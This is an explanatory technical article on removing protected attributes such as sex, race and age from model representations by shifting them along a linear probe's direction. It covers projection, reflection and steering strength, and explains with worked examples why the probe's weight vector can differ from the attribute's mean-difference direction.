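# Removing a Protected Attribute from Learned Representations by Shifting Along a Linear Probe's Direction, and Testing Whether That Direction Is Specific

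## What a linear probe reads, and three claims that are easily confused

Machine-learning models turn each input, such as a job application, a chest X-ray or a speech recording, into a list of numbers before they produce an answer. This list is called a representation, embedding or activation. Representations often carry information about the person behind the input, including protected attributes such as sex, race or age, which should play no part in a decision. Researchers look for this information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation, while leaving the model unchanged. Each probe has an associated direction, and moving a representation along it changes the probe's prediction. This edit takes little compute and no retraining, so it is an obvious way to try to remove the attribute's influence on a model's decisions. It is much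 harder to establish whether the edit does that, and whether its effects are specific to that direction.

### Points, angles and boundaries

A representation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, just as a pair of coordinates is a point on a map. The encoders in Askari and Golnari's *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) turn a chest X-ray into 512 or 768 numbers. The two operations that matter here work the same way in any number of dimensions.

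The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. It also gives the angle between the vectors, because a · b equals the length of a times the length of b times the cosine of the angle. These vectors have lengths 5 and about 2.24, so the cosine is about 0.89 and the angle is about 27 degrees. A dot product of zero means that the vectors are perpendicular.

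A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a constant b. It computes the score w · h + b for a representation h, and assigns positive scores to one group and negative scores to the other. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. The weight vector has the same dot product with any two points on the boundary, so its dot product with the step from one to the other is zero. It is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, and is called a normal vector. Dividing w by its length gives the probe direction, a vector of length one.

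The probe therefore uses only one direction in the 768-dimensional representation. A step parallel to the boundary does not change the score, however long it is. Any other step of a given length changes the score in proportion to the cosine of its angle with the probe direction.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Decodability is how well a newly trained classifier of a stated kind can predict the attribute. The kind matters because a neural network can use patterns that a linear classifier cannot.

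### How the attribute gets in

A model can encode a protected attribute without being trained to do so. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the résumés, transcripts, letters and essays from 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy through a commercial text-embedding model, which produced about 1,000 numbers per applicant. A linear model trained on those numbers distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.996, which is unsurprising because the letters say "he" and "she". When the team used language models to neutralise names, pronouns, titles and other explicit markers of gender before embedding the documents, the AUROC fell only to 0.812.

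Many weak regularities remain. Suppose, as the same paper does, that women more often have a record of public service. A vector that captures public service then also captures something about gender, and redacting pronouns won't remove it. Embedding models are built to preserve what a text is about, and much of that correlates with who wrote it.

A probe can recover information that doesn't help the model with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A small neural-network probe still recovered tense from the simplest encoder with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors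 the encoders started with. When an encoder trained on the ordinary data started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

Medical images show the same thing on a larger scale. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million stained tissue slides from 257,322 patients at one New York health system. A neural network using frozen image features predicted sex best, with an average AUROC across organs of 0.828, followed by age group (0.733) and self-reported race (0.662). Results ranged from 0.970 for sex in stomach tissue to little better than chance for race in the pancreas. The signal may come partly from anatomy, and partly from differences between groups in which diseases they have or in how a laboratory stained and scanned their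 slides. The mapping does not separate these sources.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 detection methods on chest X-ray embeddings from seven image models on one public collection and four on another. On the first collection, six to eight methods flagged sex and six or seven flagged race. These counts overstate the evidence, because three of the methods also flag synthetic data with no demographic signal. Without those three, the counts fall to between three and five out of ten. The probes in this audit detected sex easily but did not detect race at all.

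Other teams' linear probes did detect race. Askari and Golnari report AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.78, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, report a mean of 0.83 for a Black–white contrast. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the difference in data. Cajas and colleagues had at most 2,000 images per collection and merged all non-white patients into one group in the second, so their probes may have had too little to learn from. Kim and colleagues had 182,084 images for their contrast.

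### Readable, shiftable, used

So the attribute is usually there to be read. What people want to know, though, is whether it affects what the model does, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, separate the steps for speech recognition, and their distinction carries over to other models:

- The attribute is decodable: a probe can predict it from the representation.
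- An edit changes what a probe reads.
- The model's behaviour depends on the attribute. This is causal use.

"None logically entails the next," they write. Suppose a teacher marks a pile of handwritten exam scripts, and a colleague leafing through them can tell which pupils are left-handed, partly from the slant of the writing and partly from smudged ink. Someone then recopies the left-handers' scripts, correcting the slant but leaving the smudges in. This will fool a colleague who goes by slant but not one who goes by smudges, so being able to read handedness from the page did not guarantee that this edit would hide it. Nor does any of this show that slant affected the marks, since the teacher may never have paid attention to it.

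If the marks go up after the recopying, handedness still may not be the reason. Recopied scripts may just be easier to read, in which case an untidy right-hander would have gained just as much.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, explains that a probe's results are hard to relate to the model's output because researchers first train the model on its own task and then separately train the probe on the vectors the model produces. The probe's accuracy measures how well it can predict the attribute from those vectors, and is calculated without using the model's own predictions.

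Being able to decode an attribute with a linear probe does not guarantee that shifting along the probe's direction will remove it. A large enough shift must mathematically flip that probe's prediction, so the flip alone is not evidence that the edit worked. Experiments are needed to test whether the shift also changes the predictions of a newly trained probe or a probe at a later layer.

Direct tests have found that a successful edit does not establish causal use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, when the model was instructed to answer falsely. They broke the representation into thousands of candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a vector as a sum of many simpler parts. They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each lines up with the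 probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the model's answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high only on the probe measure flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only deletions moved the probe's reading about five times as far as the shared ones did.

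The probe-only features had some effect, and the contrast was weaker on held-out statements (12% against 8.5%). *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a stronger contrast for four concepts in the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, where deleting the features exclusive to the probe changed none of the model's top predictions. Truthfulness is not a protected attribute, but the argument applies whichever label the probe has learned. Kim and colleagues found much the same with sex in chest X-rays. Sex was readable at 0.942, but removing its linear trace lowered the AUROC for predicting medical findings by less than 0.001.

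### When the labels mean nothing

Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised an earlier warning about decodability itself in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a high probe score reflects the representation or only the probe's ability to learn. They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag the same wherever the word occurred. These tags contain no grammatical information, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

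| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The linear and neural network probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the control task shows that the neural network could have learned nearly any labelling and that even the linear probe could have memorised a good deal.

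Testing on new sentences doesn't protect against this, because the same words appear in them. The same problem arises when a patient has images in both the training set and the test set, so careful studies split by patient. Chen and colleagues did so for sex and race but split by case for age, so their age figure may partly reflect recognition of individual patients. Held-out data does protect when no person appears in both sets, and linear probes need that protection. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate d + 1 points however they are labelled, provided the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. With about 1,000 numbers per applicant and about 1,000 applicants to train on, a linear probe could fit almost any labels in Isley and colleagues' data, even random ones. Their 0.996 is informative because it was measured on applicants the model had not seen.

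Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks hardly resemble language. Their example is "love", which can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same tag in a control task, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. The same difficulty arises with a person's sex or race, which is a property of the whole input.

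Shuffling the real labels among inputs that share a nuisance feature tests whether a probe reads more than that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among hidden states at the same position in a model's written reasoning, and all 50 of its main probes beat their counterparts with shuffled labels. Similarly, shuffling sex labels within each hospital would test whether a probe reads more than which hospital an input came from.

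*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity is reasonable evidence that the probe hasn't just memorised its labels, but it doesn't rule out correlates. A probe on the redacted applications could easily be more accurate on the real labels than on random ones while reading career choices. High selectivity also doesn't show whether the model causally uses the information the probe reads.

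### Fairness gaps, and the question

Representations are usually edited to reduce a fairness gap, a difference between groups in how often a model errs or in what it decides. For an error rate E, the gap for group g is E(g) − E(r), where r is a reference group. Askari and Golnari use the largest group as the reference and measure the underdiagnosis rate, the rate at which a classifier calls patients with disease healthy. With one of their encoders, the gap for patients under 40 was 0.167, or nearly 17 more missed cases per hundred patients with disease. In speech recognition, the error rate is usually the share of words the system gets wrong. HuBERT, one of the systems Bourrel and colleagues tested, got 12.0% of words wrong for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.3% for native English speakers, a gap of 8.7 percentage points.

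Gaps in decisions can be even larger when the training labels are biased, which makes a readable attribute a hazard. Isley and colleagues added an artificial advantage for men to the admission scores in their training data, without giving the model anyone's gender. At the largest setting, the share of women among the top-ranked fifth of applicants fell to effectively zero.

But a gap alone does not show what caused it. There were only 36 Spanish speakers, and their recordings may have differed in other ways. Removing the linear trace of an attribute barely changed the race gap in Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray models, but it shrank the gaps for younger patients in Askari and Golnari's. When a gap shrinks, people are tempted to conclude that the model had been using the attribute.

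If shifting a model's representations along the probe direction for sex changes its answers or narrows a gap, the effect may not be specific to that direction. An equally long shift in another direction might have done the same simply by disturbing the model. The probe direction might also partly align with something else, such as disease severity or recording quality. The effect is specific only if suitable other directions fail to produce it.

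## How a representation is shifted along the probe's normal vector

Any test of specificity compares one edit with another, so the details of the edit matter. The arithmetic is simple, but researchers must choose how to obtain the direction and how far to move along it. Some common choices leave the attribute exactly as readable as before.

### From labelled examples to a direction

Researchers first run labelled inputs through the model and save each input's representation at a chosen layer. If the model produces a sequence of vectors for each input, they have to reduce the sequence to one vector. Bourrel and colleagues averaged the vectors over each speech recording. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses only a language model's vector for the last token, the final word or word fragment of a text.

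Researchers next split the examples into three parts: one to train the probe, one to choose its settings, and one left unused until they measure the result. Gao and colleagues used about 64%, 16% and 20%. Related examples, such as images of the same patient, should stay in the same part. On a collection of factual statements, RAPTOR beat a more elaborate method by 1.9 percentage points when the split was random, but by only 0.01 points when all statements about the same subject stayed together.

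The probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns its score into a probability, or a linear support-vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. Both give a weight vector w and a constant b. A logistic probe needs a penalty on large weights because, if a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up w and b always improves the fit, and the weights would grow without limit. Gao and colleagues found such a boundary in 152 of the 168 pairs of layer and dataset they checked.

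The penalty also affects the probe's direction. Gao and colleagues retrained their probes many times, each time dropping a random fifth of the examples, and compared the resulting directions. The typical cosine between two directions was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. A cosine of 0.90 is still an angle of about 26 degrees, so the direction depends noticeably on which examples are in the training set.

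Many researchers standardise the representations before training. They subtract each number's mean m and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers with a large spread don't dominate. The probe then learns weights for z = (h − m)/σ, while the edit has to happen in the original coordinates. Writing j for the position in the vector, substitution gives

w · z + b = Σ (wⱼ/σⱼ) hⱼ + (b − Σ wⱼmⱼ/σⱼ).

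The weight on each original number is therefore the learned weight divided by that number's standard deviation. The researcher should scale the vector to length one only after this division. Suppose the learned weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10. The weights in the original coordinates are then (1, 0.1), so someone who skipped the conversion would shift the representation along a direction that is off by 39 degrees. Bourrel et al. and Gao et al. both make the conversion, and from here on w and b are the converted values.

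### How far to move

The probe direction is u = w/L, where L is the length of w. Since w · u = L, adding αu to a representation h changes its score s = w · h + b by αL. All the usual versions of the edit follow from this.

| Edit | New representation | New score | Needs the person's group at the time of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | h + αu | s + αL | No |
| Move to the boundary | h − (s/L)u | 0 | No |
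| Reflection | h − 2(s/L)u | −s | No |
| Group-dependent shift | h + α(g)u, with its own α(g) for each group g | s + α(g)L | Yes |

For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −5, then L = 5 and u = (0.6, 0.8). A person whose representation is (3, 4) has a score of 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 − 5 = 20, so the representation is 20/5 = 4 units from the boundary. Moving it 4 units against u gives (3, 4) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8), which has a score of 0. Moving it 8 units gives the reflection, (−1.8, −2.4), which has a score of −20.

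A second person, at (5, 0), has a score of 10 and lies 2 units from the boundary. The edit moves this person to (3.8, −1.6). Both people now have the same score, but they are at different points on the boundary because the edit doesn't change their positions parallel to the boundary.

If a separate classifier makes the decision from a stored embedding, as in the admissions example, it then takes the edited vector as its input. If the vector comes from a layer inside a larger model, the remaining layers run on the edited vector. Bourrel and colleagues estimated their direction from averaged recordings, but added it to the vector at every time step of one layer and then ran the rest of the speech recogniser.

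All four versions need labels to train the probe, but only the group-dependent shift also needs each new person's label, which an organisation may not have or may not be allowed to ask for. Bourrel and colleagues used the speakers' known labels to shift only recordings from the group with the higher error rate. They call their experiment a diagnostic because a working product would not have those labels.

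A system could use the probe's prediction in place of the label, but it would then shift the wrong people whenever the prediction was wrong. Reflection has a similar weakness. If the probe misclassifies a woman as a man, reflection moves her representation to the female side, which matches her actual label.

### Edits that remove nothing

Shifting everyone's representation by the same amount along u removes no information about the protected attribute. The differences between representations stay the same, so a retrained probe can keep its weights and change only its intercept, from b to b − αL. Moving both people in the example 4 units against u lowers their scores from 20 and 10 to 0 and −10. Changing the intercept from −5 to 15 restores the original scores. A neural-network probe can also undo the shift in its first layer.

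After the shift, the original probe may put everyone in the same group, which can make it look as if the attribute has been completely removed. The model's behaviour can also change, because the model hasn't been retrained. If only a linear score follows the shifted representation, the shift adds the same amount to everyone's score. This can move people across a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't change their ranking or the difference between the group averages. If more layers follow, the shift can change the scores in almost any way.

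Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, compared this kind of shift with projection, using vectors for 100,000 English words. They computed a gender direction v from word pairs such as "he" and "she" rather than from a probe. Subtraction replaced every word vector x with x − v, and projection replaced it with x − (x · v)v. Before editing, the analogy "man is to woman as doctor is to" gave "nurse", and both edits changed the answer to "physician". With "footballer" in place of "doctor", the original answer was "politician", which subtraction left unchanged and projection changed to "midfielder".

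Subtraction moved every word by the same amount, but it still changed some answers. Analogy tests usually compare the angles between vectors, and those angles change when all the vectors move relative to the origin. So an edit can improve an output while leaving all the gender information in place.

Reflecting every representation across the probe's decision boundary doesn't remove the attribute. All the scores change sign, so a retrained probe can recover the attribute by reversing its weights. Reflection is better suited to testing what a model would do if its representations encoded the opposite value of the attribute, as methods such as AlterRep do for grammatical features in language models.

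Moving everyone to the boundary does remove something. Expanding the score in the formula gives

h − (s/L)u = h − (h · u)u − (b/L)u.

The first two terms on the right are the projection, which removes the component along u. The last term is an offset that is the same for every representation. In the example, projection alone sends (3, 4) to (0, 0) and (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4). Adding the offset (0.6, 0.8) to each gives the two boundary points found above.

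Dev and Phillips point out for their own version that such an offset only adds a constant to the score of any linear classifier. A retrained classifier can cancel this constant by adjusting its bias, so projecting and moving to the boundary remove the same information. The choice can still matter for a model that isn't retrained, because the boundary usually runs between the two groups, while a component of zero may be far from any representation the model normally produces.

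After either edit, every representation has the same component along u, so that component carries no information. Other directions may still encode the attribute, so researchers also use repeated projection and a method called LEACE.

### From face pictures to perpendicular directions

Projection had other uses before it was applied to fairness. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), speaker verification researchers were already using it in 2004 to remove differences between recording channels, under the name nuisance-attribute projection.

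Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets*, used a related edit to change pictures of faces. A network trained to recognise everyday objects represented each picture as a vector h of 4,096 numbers, and they fitted linear regressions from h to gender, glasses and head pose. To edit a face, they replaced the component of h along one regression's unit direction u with a chosen value λ, so that h became h − (h · u)u + λu. Further regressions turned the result back into a rough picture.

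Dark patches resembling a beard appeared at the male end of the gender direction. The team warned that such pictures were easy to overinterpret because all their regressions were linear. If λ is the same for everyone, this edit is again a projection plus a fixed offset.

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses a classifier's normal vector instead. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) produces a picture from a vector of random numbers, 512 in this paper. This vector is the generator's input rather than a representation it computes, but the edit is the same.

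The InterFaceGAN team generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score them for each attribute. For gender, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear SVM on 70% of these. The resulting boundary correctly classified 98.7% of the held-out extreme faces and 84.2% of 480,000 random ones. The direction was learned from clear-cut cases and describes ambiguous ones less well.

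Moving a vector by αu changed the face's apparent gender gradually at first. Beyond about 5 units from the boundary, the picture no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random vectors lie that far from the boundary, so a long step gives the generator an input well outside the range it was trained on.

Making a face older also tended to make it male. The directions for age and gender had a cosine of 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees, and Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to correlations in the training photographs. Their remedy was to subtract from the age direction u₁ its component along the gender direction u₂:

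u₁ − (u₁ · u₂)u₂.

This vector is perpendicular to u₂, so moving along it doesn't change the linear gender score. With a cosine of 0.49, its length is 0.87, so comparing steps of equal length requires rescaling it.

The remedy worked on the original GAN but failed in one of the two vector spaces of a newer generator, StyleGAN, where moving along the age direction also added glasses. The age direction there was already almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there was hardly anything to subtract. Moving a vector along one attribute's direction can therefore change another attribute even when the two directions are almost perpendicular.

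### Flipping one score while holding another fixed

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) combined reflection with this perpendicular step in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*. Suppose a classifier must detect hats, and men wear hats more often than women in its training photographs. The team wanted to add pairs of generated faces to the training data, where the two faces in each pair have the same hat score but opposite gender scores.

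Let u be the unit weight vector for the protected attribute, with constant b, and let v be the unit weight vector for the task. The new vector h′ has to satisfy two conditions:

v · h′ = v · h and u · h′ + b = −(u · h + b).

Many vectors do. The closest one to h is

h′ = h − 2 × (u · h + b)/(1 − c²) × (u − cv), where c = u · v.

The last bracket in the formula is Shen and colleagues' perpendicular direction, so moving along it does not change the task score. Adding this vector once to the representation changes the protected score by 1 − c², so dividing by 1 − c² makes the total change in the protected score twice its original value. When c is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary reflection.

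In the earlier example, scaling the probe to length one gives u = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and a score of 4 for the person at (3, 4). If the task score is simply the first coordinate, then v = (1, 0) and c = 0.6. The formula moves the person to (3, −6), which keeps the first coordinate at 3 and changes the protected score to −4. The step is 10 units long, compared with 8 for plain reflection. It gets longer as the two directions get closer to parallel, and no such edit exists if they are parallel.

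Ramaswamy and colleagues compared four versions of the edit by training classifiers only on the generated pictures, and this version gave the most accurate classifiers. When they added the pairs to the real photographs, the difference between the sexes in how often the classifier missed an attribute fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Both figures are averages over attributes such as hats and smiles, whose labels didn't seem to depend on the person's gender. Each has a margin of error of about five points, so the improvement is uncertain.

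The edit holds only the linear task score fixed, so the picture can still change. The team checked this with an ordinary image classifier. When they made masculine faces that were supposed to have arched eyebrows, a combination found in 2.3% of the training photographs, the classifier's eyebrow score changed by 0.41 on average. For feminine faces without arched eyebrows, which are common, it changed by 0.094. Either the generator failed to keep the eyebrows, or the classifier makes more mistakes on rare combinations.

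### More than two groups

A single boundary separates two groups, but many attributes have more than two. *EXTRACT* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses projection for two groups and a different edit for three or more. It computes the average representation μⱼ of each group j, and then the average μ of those averages. It then adds μ − μⱼ to every representation in group j, which gives all the groups the same average.

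This shift depends on each person's group, so it requires every person's label. With two groups, it moves representations along the mean-difference direction, which generally differs from the probe direction.

Guo and colleagues tested the shift on vectors for 5,407 research papers from 20 conferences, using the conference as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. A classifier's accuracy at naming a paper's conference fell from 55% to 10%, below the 13% baseline. The vectors also became less useful for predicting links such as who wrote a paper or what it cites. The share of cases with the right answer among the top ten guesses fell from 0.29 to 0.21, a drop of more than a quarter, though the team calls it minor.

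In a test with two groups, vectors representing film viewers were projected along the normal of a gender classifier. After ten rounds, accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 73% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The typical error in predicting a viewer's ratings rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

### Setting the step from a target probability

A constant shift requires choosing α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning and states that too small a shift has no real effect on a language model's behaviour, while too large a shift can degrade its performance.

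Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, calculate α separately for each input. A logistic probe converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A target probability p therefore corresponds to a target score t = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the shortest step that reaches it is

α = (t − s)/L.

If the representation is already at or beyond the target, the rule does not change it. A target of 0.5 gives t = 0, which is the same as the move to the boundary, except that it shifts only the representations of people on one side.

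Gao and colleagues use this rule in RAPTOR, with target probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, which correspond to scores of about 9.2 and −9.2. To reach the lower target, the person at (3, 4) in the earlier example would have to move 5.8 units against u, past the boundary but short of the reflection.

They ran the method on four kinds of text label (factual truth, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment), pushing language-model representations both towards and away from each. The required strengths varied enormously:

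| Absolute size of the shift, α | Lowest of the eight settings | Highest of the eight settings |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.57 | 12.38 |
| 90th percentile | 21.25 | 66.50 |
| Maximum | 67.5 | 249 |

The longest shifts were mostly in the later layers. Between 54% and 83% of cases needed a shift, and the rest were already past the target.

Part of the variation comes from the probe. The step is inversely proportional to L, and a stronger penalty on large weights makes L smaller. Two probes with nearly the same direction can therefore need very different steps to reach the same probability. A fixed α avoids this problem, but it affects the score differently at different layers.

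The probe's output reached its target in every case, as the formula guarantees. The effect on the text was much weaker. Gao and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly film reviews expressed the intended sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the 160 cases where every version was usable, the average rating rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it.

In one published example, the team shifted the representation towards hate speech until the probe classified it as such with at least 99.99% confidence. The model then generated the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

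## Why the probe's normal vector can differ from the attribute's own direction

A linear probe is trained to find the weights that best separate two groups, and those weights need not point from one group's mean to the other's. The probe can give weight to features unrelated to the attribute because they help cancel noise in the related ones. Shifting a representation along the probe's direction then changes features that don't differ between the groups and leaves part of the real difference in place.

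### Weights and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use brain recordings to illustrate the problem. If sensor 1 picks up a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and sensor 2 picks up only the heartbeat, then subtracting sensor 2 from sensor 1 recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Sensor 2's weight is as large as sensor 1's, although sensor 2 picks up none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

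Haufe and colleagues therefore separate a classifier's weight vector, which they call a filter, from the pattern it detects. The filter lists the number to multiply each measurement by to estimate the signal, while the pattern lists how much each measurement changes when the signal changes. In the heartbeat case, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

The pattern a can be computed from the weights w. Up to scale,

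a = Σₕw,

where Σₕ is the covariance matrix of the representations, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. This amounts to taking each number in the representation and computing its covariance with the probe's score. When the signal is membership of one of two groups, the pattern of the label itself is the mean-difference direction.

If a feature is a length in centimetres, the difference between the group averages is also in centimetres, but the probe's weight for that feature is in score points per centimetre. Switching to millimetres multiplies the mean difference by ten and divides the weight by ten. The weight vector converts representations into scores, and it does not necessarily make sense as a step from one representation to another.

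### The best weights for two groups

Let δ be the vector from one group's average to the other's, and suppose that both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ around their own averages. With probe weights w, the groups' average scores differ by w · δ, and the scores within each group have variance wᵀΣw, which is the sum of wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs of features. A good probe makes the gap large compared with the spread, so the quantity to maximise is

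(w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting its derivative to zero gives Σw = kδ for some number k. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives the answer:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both groups follow normal distributions, no other score separates them with a higher AUROC (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*), and logistic regression reaches the same direction given enough data. In practice, trained probes come fairly close to it. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026), the directions from logistic regression and the discriminant had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.84.

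The probe direction equals the mean-difference direction only if multiplying δ by Σ doesn't change the direction of δ. This is true when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and in a few other special cases.

### An example with two features

Suppose each representation has two features and the two groups are equally large. Within each group, the features are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The group means differ by one unit on feature 1 and not at all on feature 2, so δ = (1, 0).

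With weights of the form (1, −c), the gap between the groups' average scores is 1 for any c, because the groups don't differ on feature 2. The variance of the scores is 1 − 1.6c + c², which is smallest at c = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. The best weights are therefore proportional to (1, −0.8). This vector is about 39 degrees from δ (cosine 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78).

The scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the two groups' averages are 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations apart. With the cut-off halfway between them, the probe misclassifies a person only if their score is more than 0.83 standard deviations from their own group's average, in the direction of the other group. If the scores are normally distributed, the probe's accuracy is about 80%, compared with 69% using feature 1 alone.

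Now project out the probe direction. Only the component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1)/1.28, survives. Along it:

- the gap between the averages is 0.8/1.28 = 0.62;
- the variance is (0.64 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8)/1.64 = 1.78, so the standard deviation is 1.33;
- the averages are 0.62/1.33 = 0.47 standard deviations apart.

Half of 0.47 is about 0.23, which gives an accuracy of about 59%. The original probe now gives everyone the same score, but a retrained one still does better than guessing.

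Projecting out δ instead leaves only feature 2, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the best accuracy is 50%. In this case, δ removes the attribute completely even though it is 39 degrees away from the probe's direction, which leaves some of the attribute behind.

A group-dependent shift has the same flaw. Moving one group along the probe direction until its average score matches the other group's requires a displacement of (0.61, −0.49). This closes 61% of the gap on feature 1 but creates a gap of 0.49 on feature 2, where there was none. A retrained probe then reaches about 60% accuracy, whereas shifting by δ instead would make the two groups identical.

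Standardising the features doesn't help. Both already have variance 1 in this example, and the trouble comes from their correlation.

### Penalties and small samples

A penalty on large weights changes how far the probe leans towards cancelling noise. Sadeghi and Becker describe this with a family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When λ is zero this is the best classifier, and as λ grows it turns into the mean difference. For the two-feature example:

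| λ | Direction | Angle from δ | Accuracy as a probe | Best accuracy after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 80% | 59% |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 76% | 56% |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 4° | 70% | 51% |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% | 50% |

Researchers usually choose the probe's regularization penalty by how well the probe predicts the attribute on held-out data, but this doesn't select the direction that removes the attribute best.

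Haufe and colleagues tested how penalties affect a classifier's weights in a 64-channel simulation where they knew the true pattern. They created 100 datasets in which a distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal 10%. The weights of an unpenalised logistic classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Adding a penalty raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. Patterns computed from the same classifiers with the covariance formula reached 0.96 to 0.99, so the classifiers had found the signal even when their weights differed substantially from its pattern.

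Small samples add a different error. A representation of 768 numbers has a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries, and fitting a probe means estimating them, at least implicitly, from perhaps a few thousand people. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, a logistic probe's boundary approaches the one with the widest margin as its penalty shrinks to zero, and that boundary depends on the few examples nearest to it.

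The mean difference needs no covariance matrix, but sampling error can still pull its estimate away from the true direction. Suppose there are 768 independent features of variance 1 and the true difference δ has length 2, enough for an accuracy of 84%. With 100 people per group, each entry of the estimated difference has an error variance of 0.02, so the full error vector is about 3.9 units long, nearly twice the length of δ. The typical cosine between the estimate and δ is only 0.45. With 10,000 people per group, it is 0.98.

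In real language models, a probe's weights seem to be less stable than its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the two for 150 probes in two models, and the weights varied more with the questions in the training set. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The pattern and the mean difference were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99.

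### Correlated attributes, and what balancing repairs

In the examples so far, the mean difference has matched the attribute's own direction by construction. It no longer does when the attribute is correlated with something else in the training data. Suppose feature 1 responds to sex and feature 2 to age, and the women in the sample are older, enough to raise their average on feature 2 by 0.4. Then the mean difference is δ = (1, 0.4), which is 22 degrees away from feature 1. The probe's weights become proportional to (0.68, −0.4), about 30 degrees away on the other side, so both directions now mix age with sex.

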